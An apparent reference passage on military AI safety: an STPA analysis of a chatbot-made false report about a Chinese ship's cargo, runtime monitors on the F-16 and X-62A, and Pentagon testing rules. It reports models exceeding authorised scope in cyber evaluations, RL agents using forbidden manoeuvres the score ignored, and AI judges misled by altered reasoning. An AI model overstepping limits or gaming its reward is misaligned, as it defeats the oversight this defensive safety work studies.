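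Nobody can give an error rate for the chatbot in this case, because its name is unknown. Published rates for other chatbots are a poor substitute. NewsGuard (2025), a company that tracks false news, tested 11 chatbots in June 2025 on false claims then spreading online. Of 330 responses, 94 (28 per cent) contained false information, 38 gave no answer and 198 corrected the claim. The false claim they repeated most widely was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran. A chatbot that uses public sources to interpret a Chinese ship's cargo could easily pick up similar stories. But the figures do not show how often a model released in 2026 would misread a manifest, because they combine all 11 products, are more than a year old, and cover only claims that NewsGuard chose because they were false. The Maritime Executive says that recent frontier models make up fewer results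 but still err, but it gives no rate. A useful figure would come from testing a named model, on a stated date, with manifests whose true contents the testers knew. No such test of the military's chatbots is public.

Even a low error rate per statement can produce many faulty reports. If a report contains 20 statements and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so about one report in three would contain an error.

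### How formatting removes the signs of doubt

Intelligence analysts have conventions for expressing doubt. They write "probably" or "possibly", state how confident they are, describe how good each source is, and separate what a source reported from their own conclusions. Informal notes show doubt in other ways, such as question marks, gaps and unresolved contradictions.

A standard report has fixed headings and an assured tone. If an analyst asks a language model to turn notes into such a report, the note "pumps, might be nuclear-related, need to check" can become "Cargo: components for a nuclear weapons programme". The new line contains less information than the note but looks more authoritative. The model may also add phrases like "with moderate confidence" because such reports usually contain them, even though nobody has made that judgement.

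The format also suggests that a trained person has read the intelligence and followed the usual procedure. That was a reasonable assumption when only people wrote these reports. Schuler thinks the familiar layout made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report. The report is not public, so it is unclear whether the chatbot's first answer contained warnings that disappeared in the second step.

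### A step-by-step analysis with STPA

Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers using it look for decisions that would be dangerous in some circumstances, then ask why a competent person or a working program might make them. The analysis below is this reference's own and relies on press accounts. An investigator with access to the orders and computer logs would probably change parts of it.

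STPA starts with the losses that the system must avoid:

- L1: People on the ship, in the boarding team or in the aircraft are killed or injured.
- L2: The United States and China fight each other.
- L3: A real shipment of nuclear weapons components gets through.

L3 is necessary because a navy could avoid the other two losses by never boarding a ship. Two hazards can lead to these losses. In H1, armed forces act against a ship because of a claim that the original intelligence does not support. In H2, a ship carrying real components sails on because nobody reports it or nobody believes the report.

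The next step is to map the control structure, which means listing who can direct whom and what feedback each of them gets.

| Who decides | What they decide | What they learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who approve AI tools | Which tools analysts may use, and for what | Usage figures and reports of errors |
| Analyst | What to ask the chatbot, and what to circulate | The chatbot's answers |
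| Commander | Whether to prepare, board or stop | Intelligence reports and messages from the force |
| Reviewing officials | Whether to recommend a halt | The original intelligence |
| Boarding team and aircrews | How to approach and board | Their orders and what they see |

Each of these people acts on what they believe about the thing they control, which STPA calls a process model. The commander's beliefs about the cargo were based on information that had passed through a database, a chatbot, an analyst and a report template. In the public accounts, only the reviewing officials went back to the original intelligence, and by then aircraft were already flying.

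Engineers then consider four ways in which each decision can be unsafe.

| Decision | Not made | Made | Made too early or too late | Ended too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst circulates a report | A true warning never reaches the commander (H2) | The report presents a chatbot's guess as a finding (H1) | It goes out before anyone has compared it with the manifest (H1) | It stays in databases after officials reject it (H1) |
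| Commander orders a boarding | A ship with real components sails on (H2) | The cargo is harmless (H1) | The order comes before the check (H1) | The boarding continues after doubts arise (H1) |
| Officials halt the operation | The boarding goes ahead on a false claim (H1) | They stop a justified boarding (H2) | The halt comes after the team is on deck (H1) | They lift it before they finish checking (H1) |

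If CNN's sources are right, the analyst circulated a chatbot's error as a finding. It is not public whether the commander had already ordered the boarding or only the preparations for it. The halt came in time, but the table shows that it would have been useless if it had come only a little later.

The last step is to write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe decision could come about. Four fit this case:

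- The analyst believes that the chatbot has found a statement in the intelligence, when it has drawn a conclusion of its own. The answer gives no sources that would correct this belief.
- The commander assumes that a person assessed the cargo because the report looks like every other report. Nothing in it reveals how the analyst used AI.
- Everyone on the staff assumes that somebody else has checked the claim, because no rule makes the check a condition for launching aircraft.
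- A second analyst is asked to confirm the claim, puts the same documents into the same chatbot and gets the same answer. The commander now has two reports with only one source. No account suggests that this happened, but the safeguards should prevent it.

If engineers had listed the system's parts and asked how each could fail, they would have missed most of what went wrong. They would have found one failure, the chatbot's misidentification of the cargo, and the obvious remedy would have been a better chatbot. Everything else worked as intended. The formatting tool formatted the report correctly, the network delivered it, and the commander reacted promptly to a grave warning.

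Most of the scenarios would still apply if a tired analyst had misread the manifest without AI. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none. AI has made such mistakes quicker to produce and made them look professional. One source told CNN that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster" (BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*).

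STPA does not estimate probabilities, so it cannot show which scenario to spend money on first. Its results also depend on how someone draws the control structure, and a missing check is easy to identify after the press has reported it. The method would be more useful if the Pentagon applied it before giving analysts a tool, but a real headquarters makes hundreds of kinds of decisions, and a full analysis would take far longer than filling in a three-row table.

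### Source links for every claim

If each claim in the report had linked to its source passage, a reader could have opened the intelligence on the manifest and checked whether it mentioned nuclear components. By 2024, US intelligence analysts already had a tool called Osiris that wrote annotated summaries, according to Fortune (2024).

A link to a source is useful only if someone follows it. Language models can cite documents that do not exist, which software can detect, or real documents that do not support the claim, which is harder to notice. The reader has to check that the passage establishes the statement and does not just mention the same ship. Where a model has combined several passages, the report should present the result as an inference and link to all of them. At three minutes a claim, checking 20 claims takes an hour. Some readers will lack clearance for the intercepted communications,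 so a cleared colleague would have to check those claims on their behalf and sign the result.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller version, called provenance recording, in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. The software records each input's source, arrival time and route, and links every output to the evidence for it. It must do this when it creates each item, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the record afterwards. They found that systems in use rarely record such data.

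They also give an invented example of what can happen without it. A system maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships and passes it from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences with the observations without marking which is which, so the officer who takes over cannot tell them apart. A false report about a ship's cargo could do similar damage if it stayed in an intelligence database, where a chatbot might later retrieve it as a classified source.

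### Labels on AI-written text

Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they looked more closely at the report, which suggests that the report had no clear label disclosing it. Such a label is easy to add and might have prompted them to look sooner. But safety engineers rank warnings such as labels below safeguards that work without human attention. If most reports come to have the same label, readers will stop noticing it.

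A good label describes what the AI did, because "AI corrected the spelling" and "AI identified the cargo" call for very different amounts of checking. Richard and colleagues give the right level of detail in their own paper, disclosing that language models helped them search the literature, organise data and edit the text, and that people conducted the interviews and checked the output. A military label would also have to stay with the information when it is copied into another document, since the label can easily be lost when someone summarises a report.

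### An independent check before force

The check against the original intelligence worked, but it came very late. The remedy is to require it before aircraft take off or a team prepares to board. There was probably time for an earlier check, because a cargo ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day. A commander who wants to board one usually has hours to decide, whereas the Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute.

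As with target recognition, a second check achieves nothing if it repeats the errors of the first, so this check has to be independent of the chatbot's reasoning. Suppose that one in 1,000 suspicious ships carries nuclear components, and that the chatbot identifies every such ship but also flags 1 per cent of the others. Only 9 per cent of its alarms will be correct. If an analyst working from the original documents rejects 95 per cent of the false alarms and none of the true ones, 67 per cent of the remaining alarms will be correct.

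The numbers are invented, but they show that even a good check can leave a claim about a very rare cargo in serious doubt. A commander should look for another source, such as the port where the ship was loaded. The checker should also read the documents before seeing the chatbot's conclusion, to avoid automation bias.

A second AI model could do the check faster, but the evidence for using one is weak. Richard and colleagues cite work on language models that judge other AI systems. In the first benchmark with expert annotations, no judge did well on every kind of task. In another experiment, researchers changed the reasoning that a system displayed but not its actions, and false positives rose by up to 90 per cent. A well-written but mistaken explanation might mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

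According to CNN's sources, different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. BOL News, citing a source familiar with current policy, reports that there is also no clear guidance on how human oversight should prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire when AI helps with targeting. A short common rule could name the person who must confirm the claim, require that person to use the original intelligence, and withhold the launch order until they have done so.

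### Approval for named tasks only

*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, appeared in The Cipher Brief before CNN's story. He argues that the Pentagon should approve each model for specific uses rather than as "safe for government" in general. He would let general models organise the work, but use specialised tools that have passed tests for the task to do it.

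This would have addressed the ship case, because someone would have had to test the chatbot at identifying cargo before an analyst could use it for that. It applies the principle, familiar from Maven, that a test result is valid only in the domain where it was obtained. It also conflicts with the Pentagon's current aim of giving AI models to all three million of its personnel.

A list of approved tasks is hard to enforce unless the software blocks other uses, because a chatbot accepts any question. An agency could, for example, give analysts a formatting tool that cannot search intelligence databases. Even formatting would need careful approval, since in this case it helped conceal the error. The tool should preserve every expression of doubt, and engineers can test this by giving it uncertain notes and counting how many of the doubts remain in the output.

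The former officer also argues that high-performing AI is the safest AI, which is only partly true. A more accurate chatbot makes fewer mistakes, but its users get used to correct answers and check them less, as Patriot crews did.

### How to test AI agents in command and control

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. An agent is a language model with software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps, using tools, a memory and sometimes other agents. If one of these agents misreads a manifest, other agents may use its conclusion before any analyst sees it. The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

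Richard and colleagues, working in a programme run by Arcadia Impact, asked how much confidence current testing methods could justify. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test and whether an agent would fit that assumption. They ran no tests themselves, and they acknowledge that their conclusions are mainly inferences and that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

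They found eight assumptions that testers normally make, and agents weaken all of them. For example, an agent chooses its own sources as it works, so testers may not know what inputs it will receive. An agent with a memory can change its behaviour without any new version, so a test result may stop being valid even if nobody changes the software. When agents send each other messages in ordinary language, an error can seem more credible each time one of them passes it on, so parts that work separately may not work together.

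The remedy they propose is to make narrower claims and to match each one with suitable evidence. They set out ten claims, several of which would apply to a system that writes intelligence reports:

- The system has a limited role. It might summarise shipping records, for instance, but have no authority to identify weapons components.
- Testers examine the path to an answer as well as the answer. A report on the ship might look plausible, while the record of the searches would show that no document mentioned nuclear components.
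- A separate program blocks certain actions until they satisfy a written rule. It could stop the release of any report that might lead to the use of force until a named person had approved it.
- Testers run the same task many times. If the system finds nuclear components in 7 runs out of 20, a single run is worth little. But 20 identical answers can all be wrong.

They also recommend planting known errors at the points where one agent hands work to another, to see whether a later step catches them. An STPA diagram of the control structure can help testers choose those points. During a drill, an agency could test people the same way by sending a report that misstates a ship's cargo through a headquarters.

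They warn that automatic checks at these handoffs catch messages with the wrong format or impossible values, but not well-formed messages with false content. The report about the Chinese ship was well-formed but false, so such checks would not have caught it.

Some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring the system in service, so approval would need an expiry date and someone responsible for renewing it. Commercial developers have not solved the testing problem either. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had exceeded their authorised scope during cyber evaluations.

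The paper excludes chatbots that answer a single question and keep no memory, though the analyst in the ship case may have used one. It lists human supervision as one of the eight assumptions but proposes no claims or tests for it, because that would require experiments with people. Human supervision was the only safeguard that worked in the ship case in spring 2026. Richard and colleagues do suggest recording how often operators reject a system's recommendations, and why. A low rejection rate could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking, and planting errors is one way to find out which.

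## Automatic collision avoidance and AI pilots on the F-16

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship because they happened to go back to the original intelligence. On the F-16 fighter, a last check runs automatically throughout the flight. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service with the US Air Force since late 2014, can take over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It follows hand-written rules and protects human pilots, but engineers now want a similar safeguard for aircraft flown by machine-learning programs.

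In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts that his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and ended the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder himself, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

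### From terrain map to recovery

The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights. Its computer uses satellite positioning and the aircraft's altitude to continually predict the path the jet would follow if an automatic recovery began at once. The system takes over only when that path no longer clears the terrain by a set buffer. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the jet is clear of the ground.

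The computer has to predict the recovery as well as the dive. A jet diving steeply at 5,000 metres will hit the ground if nobody acts, but the pilot still has plenty of time to pull out and may be diving on purpose.

As a simplified example, suppose an F-16 dives towards flat ground at 250 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees. A 5 g pull-up takes effect after one second. It bends the flight path upwards at a net 4 g, because about 1 g only offsets gravity.

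- During the delay, the jet loses 250 × sin 45° × 1 = 177 metres.
- The pull-up follows an arc of radius v² ÷ a = 250² ÷ (4 × 9.81) = 1,593 metres.
- Before it is level, the jet loses another 1,593 × (1 − cos 45°) = 467 metres.
- The recovery therefore needs about 640 metres of height (177 + 467, or 643 before rounding), with no margin.

At 1,000 metres the pilot has 357 metres to spare, which the dive will use up in two seconds. Engineers call these two seconds the time available. It reaches zero at the height from which a recovery would just touch the ground. The table shows the same calculation for other dive angles at the same speed, along with the height at which 1.5 seconds remain.

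| Dive angle | Height the recovery needs | Height with 1.5 seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 338 m | 526 m |
| 45° | 643 m | 908 m |
| 60° | 1,013 m | 1,338 m |

In the 45-degree case, the jet travels 1.3 kilometres forward before it levels out. Real terrain can rise over that distance, so the computer has to check the ground ahead as well as the ground below. A jet that starts upside down also needs longer to roll upright, and it loses another 177 metres of altitude for each extra second.

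### Why avoiding the ground ranks third

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, gives the system's three main requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without interruption.
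3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Engineers chose this order because they had learned from earlier systems how pilots respond to false alarms. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) wrote that pilots quickly learned to ignore ground warnings or switched the equipment off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb with no collision imminent, would probably be enough to make pilots turn the system off. Suppose one design could prevent 98 per cent of crashes but annoys half of all pilots so much that they disable it, while another could prevent 90 per cent and every pilot leaves it on. The first would prevent 49 per cent of crashes and the second 90 per cent.

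In 1995, researchers studied when pilots would find an intervention unwelcome. They had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles, start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rate the timing and their anxiety. The engineers used these ratings to set the limit at 1.5 seconds of available time. A recovery that starts with less time than this available does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the 45-degree dive, the system should therefore act between 908 and 643 metres.

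The developers also reduced unwanted activations by requiring terrain data accurate enough to avoid false alarms and by blocking the manoeuvre during landing and aerial refuelling. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection than the normal mode. They can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust the system more.

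Because of these choices, Auto GCAS will not start a recovery if the aircraft is too slow, if its nose is at too steep an angle to the airflow, or if a supporting sensor has failed. It may therefore do nothing in some crashes even though it is working as required.

### The record of Auto GCAS

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin claims 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the true total may now be higher. Both counts already exceed the Air Force's 2016 forecast that the system would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life.

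Neither organisation gives a corresponding count of crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. That figure describes the system's capability, and calculating its success rate in service would also require a count of failures. Flight tests that ended in 2010 give better evidence that the mechanism works. The system performed 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights with no failures, though test pilots deliberately set up the dives that triggered them.

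A flawed analysis of accident data also contributed to pilots' wait of some 20 years for the system. According to Shapiro, the system was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of the analysis. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis counted accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. After adding the hours, he concluded that the system addressed more than three quarters of deaths in fighter aircraft.

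### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which an independent monitor hands control to a simpler backup when the main controller nears a hazard. The main controller can be a human, a conventional program or a neural network. Engineers verify the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism, so they do not have to prove that the main controller always behaves safely. They also do not have to repeat that work when the main controller changes, which is a great advantage with learned software that developers keep retraining.

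The monitor must do more than check whether the aircraft is safe now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can stop it in time. The monitor therefore approves a command only if a safe recovery will still be available after the next step. In symbols, let x be the present state (position, speed and so on) and u the command that the main controller wants to give. A model F predicts the state one step later:

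x′ = F(x, u)

The monitor then simulates the backup manoeuvre starting from x′. If φ(i; x′) is the state after i steps of that manoeuvre, the monitor accepts u only when

φ(i; x′) ∈ A for i = 0, …, N − 1, and φ(N; x′) ∈ B.

A is the set of acceptable states, such as those above the ground. B is the set of states in which the vehicle can safely remain for as long as necessary. For a jet, these have to be states it can keep flying through, such as those along a wide circle. If either condition fails, the backup takes over.

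Suppose the monitor in the 45-degree example checks every tenth of a second, during which the jet falls 18 metres. At 670 metres, it predicts that the jet will be at 652 metres at the next check. Recovery needs 643 metres, so the monitor allows the dive to continue. At 652 metres, another step would take the jet to 635 metres, which is too low, so the monitor rejects the command and starts the recovery. The backup always starts from a state that the monitor approved one step earlier, so if the predictions are right, the main controller cannot put the aircraft in a position from which the backup can't recover.

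Those predictions rest on several assumptions:

- The sensors must be right. If the navigation unit had the jet's attitude wrong, Auto GCAS could roll it upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore tests whether incoming data are plausible and blocks the manoeuvre when it finds a fault.
- The computer must finish its prediction in time, and the backup must respond as quickly as the model assumes. In the example, an extra half-second costs 88 metres.
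- The backup must work from every state in which it might take over. If damage limits the jet to a net 3 g, the recovery needs about 800 metres instead of 643, and a monitor that still assumes 4 g will start it too late.
- The monitor must know about the hazard. A terrain map does not show other aircraft, for which the Air Force has developed a separate system.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup controller in a cyber-physical system (CPS), a machine under software control, need not be verified in advance. The monitor checks each recovery plan in flight and keeps the last one that passed. If the backup then proposes a bad plan, the vehicle follows the stored one. In simulations of groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.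 This approach makes the prediction model even more important, since nobody has checked the backup beforehand.

Several monitors on one aircraft can also conflict. If a jet is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, a climb straight ahead may avoid the ground but take the jet out of the area. Some designs deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the jet may cross the boundary. Others look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but they cost more and take longer to develop.

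### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that can fly under experimental software. Its best-known AI trials were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The trials grew out of a 2020 contest between simulated aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one of the contest's eight finalists, which switched between several learned policies, each specialised for part of a dogfight.

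In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score, and gradually favours the actions that score well. This training does not teach it to follow a rule that the score leaves out. The program that won the 2020 contest beat a human F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights, relying heavily on head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. A simulated collision lowers the score only if developers include a penalty for it, so they had to make such programs obey the training rules before flying them near a real aircraft.

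DARPA announced in April 2024 that the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights included dogfights in September 2023 against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The total number of lines changed does not separate corrections to learned behaviour from other changes, such as those to the aircraft's own systems. The team changed an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight, so results from an early flight are weak evidence of how the final software would behave. This makes it especially useful to have a monitor that stays the same while the rest of the system changes.

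The trials were also easier than combat. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that a learned agent flew several sorties against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons systems. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, states that the X-62A leaves out real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The AI presumably received its opponent's position as data and did not have to find and identify another aircraft itself.

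Test planners have good reasons for such limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies STPA, the hazard analysis used on the ship case, to a proposed two-aircraft formation flight controlled by a neural network with a runtime monitor. A human would fly the aircraft into and out of the test area. The two aircraft would stay far enough apart for a safety pilot to recover. The team would plan and simulate every scenario in advance, and none would include an adversary.

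*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) also tested a safety filter over a learned controller in a simulation of the X-62A. The filter changes each command as little as possible while keeping the aircraft away from collisions and inside a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates, rather than waiting and then switching to a backup. The researchers designed the filter on a simple model of flight, then tried it on a more detailed one and tuned its parameters there to keep the aircraft within its limits. The mathematical guarantee applied to the simple model, and a real jet differs from both models.

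*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a filter of this type flew on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024 and passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The pilot was human, but the result is encouraging for AI as well because the filter does not depend on who gives the commands. However, a learned controller might push the aircraft into combinations of speed and attitude that no test pilot thought of trying.

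### Collaborative combat aircraft

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. It plans to buy more than a thousand. One candidate, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off in California on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

An investigation by General Atomics and the Air Force into the crash of a YFQ-42A drone in California found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (General Atomics, *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the crash a malfunction of the AI system. However, the published findings do not mention machine learning, so the crash should count as a failure of flight control software and not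 as evidence about AI pilots.

The YFQ-42 mishap is relevant to runtime assurance. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, explains that the autopilot was a new one for hard manoeuvres and had flown only about 43 times. The company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on aircraft that manoeuvre gently. The limits that protect the jet from overstress were part of the new autopilot's calculations. If a monitor took its weight and balance figures from the same source as the autopilot, it would predict the recovery wrongly for the same reason that the autopilot flew wrongly. Engineers would have to give the monitor an independent estimate of weight and balance, for instance from how the aircraft responds to its controls.

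Flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that the jet had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. The test shows that the aircraft can launch the missile, but no airliner or friendly jet was nearby that anyone could have mistaken for the target.

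### Which weapon limits a monitor can check

A runtime monitor needs a boundary that it can calculate from measurements. Height above ground works well because terrain changes slowly, instruments can measure altitude, and everyone agrees that a jet should not hit the ground. The law of armed conflict does not provide a boundary that can be calculated this way. It requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, and it prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Whether a strike meets those conditions depends on who is inside a building, what they are doing and what the attack would achieve, which the aircraft's instruments do not measure.

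An engineer could replace the legal question with a numerical threshold, for example by allowing a launch only when recognition software is at least 95 per cent confident that it sees a missile launcher. The monitor could enforce that rule perfectly, but the confidence figure comes from a learned model that may be badly calibrated, and recognising a launcher does not reveal whether a family is sheltering beside it. At Minab, the school stood at the coordinates in the targeting record, so a monitor that compared the missiles' aim point with that record would have approved the strike.

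Some limits on a weapon are measurable, though, and a monitor could enforce them against a learned controller:

| Limit | What the monitor measures | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Position relative to a boundary | Who is inside the boundary |
| Time | Time since a human gave permission | What has changed since then |
| Target speed | Radar measurements of the object | Whether a fast object is hostile |
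| Number of shots | Weapons already fired | Whether the next shot is justified |

An area limit has to allow for the time an aircraft needs to turn. A jet flying straight at the boundary at 250 metres per second needs about 1,300 metres to turn alongside it in a level 5 g turn, plus 250 metres if the response takes a second. Enforcing the limit also depends on knowing the jet's position, so an enemy who falsifies satellite navigation signals can in effect shift the boundary. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends such checks from single manoeuvres to whole missions. Its method checks whether a command would leave a vehicle able to avoid restricted areas and finish its route within its remaining budget. An armed drone could use the same method to keep enough fuel to return home.

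A minimum target speed for automatic fire might have helped in one of the Patriot shootdowns. A threshold of 1,000 metres per second would have excluded the Tornado and still allowed automatic fire at Scuds, which flew at roughly 1,680. A human would then have had to decide whether to fire at anti-radiation missiles below that speed. The rule would probably not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track may well have had a ballistic missile's speed.

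Firing a weapon also makes it harder to follow the central rule of runtime assurance, that a safe recovery must remain available after the next step. Before launch, the system can simply not fire, but after launch there may be no safe recovery unless the missile can receive an order to turn away or destroy itself. The monitor therefore has to check the missile's whole possible flight before release. A missile that flies for 30 seconds at 900 metres per second can travel 27 kilometres, so one fired by a drone 20 kilometres inside its permitted area could still hit something outside that area.

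Measurable limits work best when they enforce a judgement that a person has already made. For example, a commander might confirm that a stretch of desert contains only enemy vehicles and authorise attacks there for a limited time. The monitor can keep the weapon within that area and time, but it cannot check whether the commander was right, and the judgement soon goes out of date. A civilian bus travelling at 60 kilometres per hour could get from the edge of a square ten kilometres wide to its centre within five minutes of the commander's last check.

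## How much testing and argument it takes to show that a system is safe

With a runtime monitor, engineers don't have to prove everything about the software it checks, but they still have to show that the whole weapon, including its crew, is safe enough to use. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, as saying that people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Two Pentagon documents set out the testing meant to provide this confidence: Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, and Manual 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI, in which typical users try a system in realistic conditions.

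### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that either kind will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask the operator.

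The directive's definition of failure covers failures caused by human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. A weapon whose target recogniser works as designed has therefore still failed if a decoy causes it to attack a bus. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. Including the mission is sensible, since a weapon could avoid all unintended engagements by never firing. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the Pentagon's research branch to oversee.

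Testers also need to know which engagements to count as unintended. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The Pentagon's directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one, so two testers could watch the same trial and disagree about whether it succeeded.

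Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming missiles, such as a Patriot battery, must be tested but are normally exempt from this review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles or to software that is not part of a weapon, so it would not have covered the chatbot in the ship case.

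The Department of Defense amended the original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in 2017 and replaced it with the present text in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

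The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as continuing to perform even outside the intended conditions. CSET found both ideas missing from the Pentagon's AI principles. The memorandum also orders standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October, but allows officials to keep them unpublished.

### Manual 5000.101

The most useful requirement in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, is that testers must keep one set of examples that developers never see. The Pentagon's test office still listed the manual on its web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* in March 2026, and no revision appears to be public.

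| Data | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | To check its learning and tune its settings | Yes |
| Test | To find what the finished model can and cannot do | Yes |
| Independent test | To measure performance in realistic use, including on unfamiliar and faulty inputs | No |

The manual also requires testers to attack the system, for example by corrupting its data, and to evaluate whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. Programme managers must decide in advance what would trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must support ways to disengage a misbehaving system or return it to an earlier version.

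The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because test procedures for them are not mature. This excludes both the machine-learning pilots of the X-62A and the chatbot that misread the ship's cargo. Excluding these kinds of AI is better than treating existing tests as suitable for them, but the armed forces are already using generative AI on a very large scale.

Operational tests come late in a programme. For the developmental tests that engineers run earlier, the Department of Defense published two guidebooks in 2025, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* and the *DTE of AS Guidebook*, which covers autonomous systems. The department's office in charge of developmental testing acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has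 become challenging for many AI components.

### How many trials it takes

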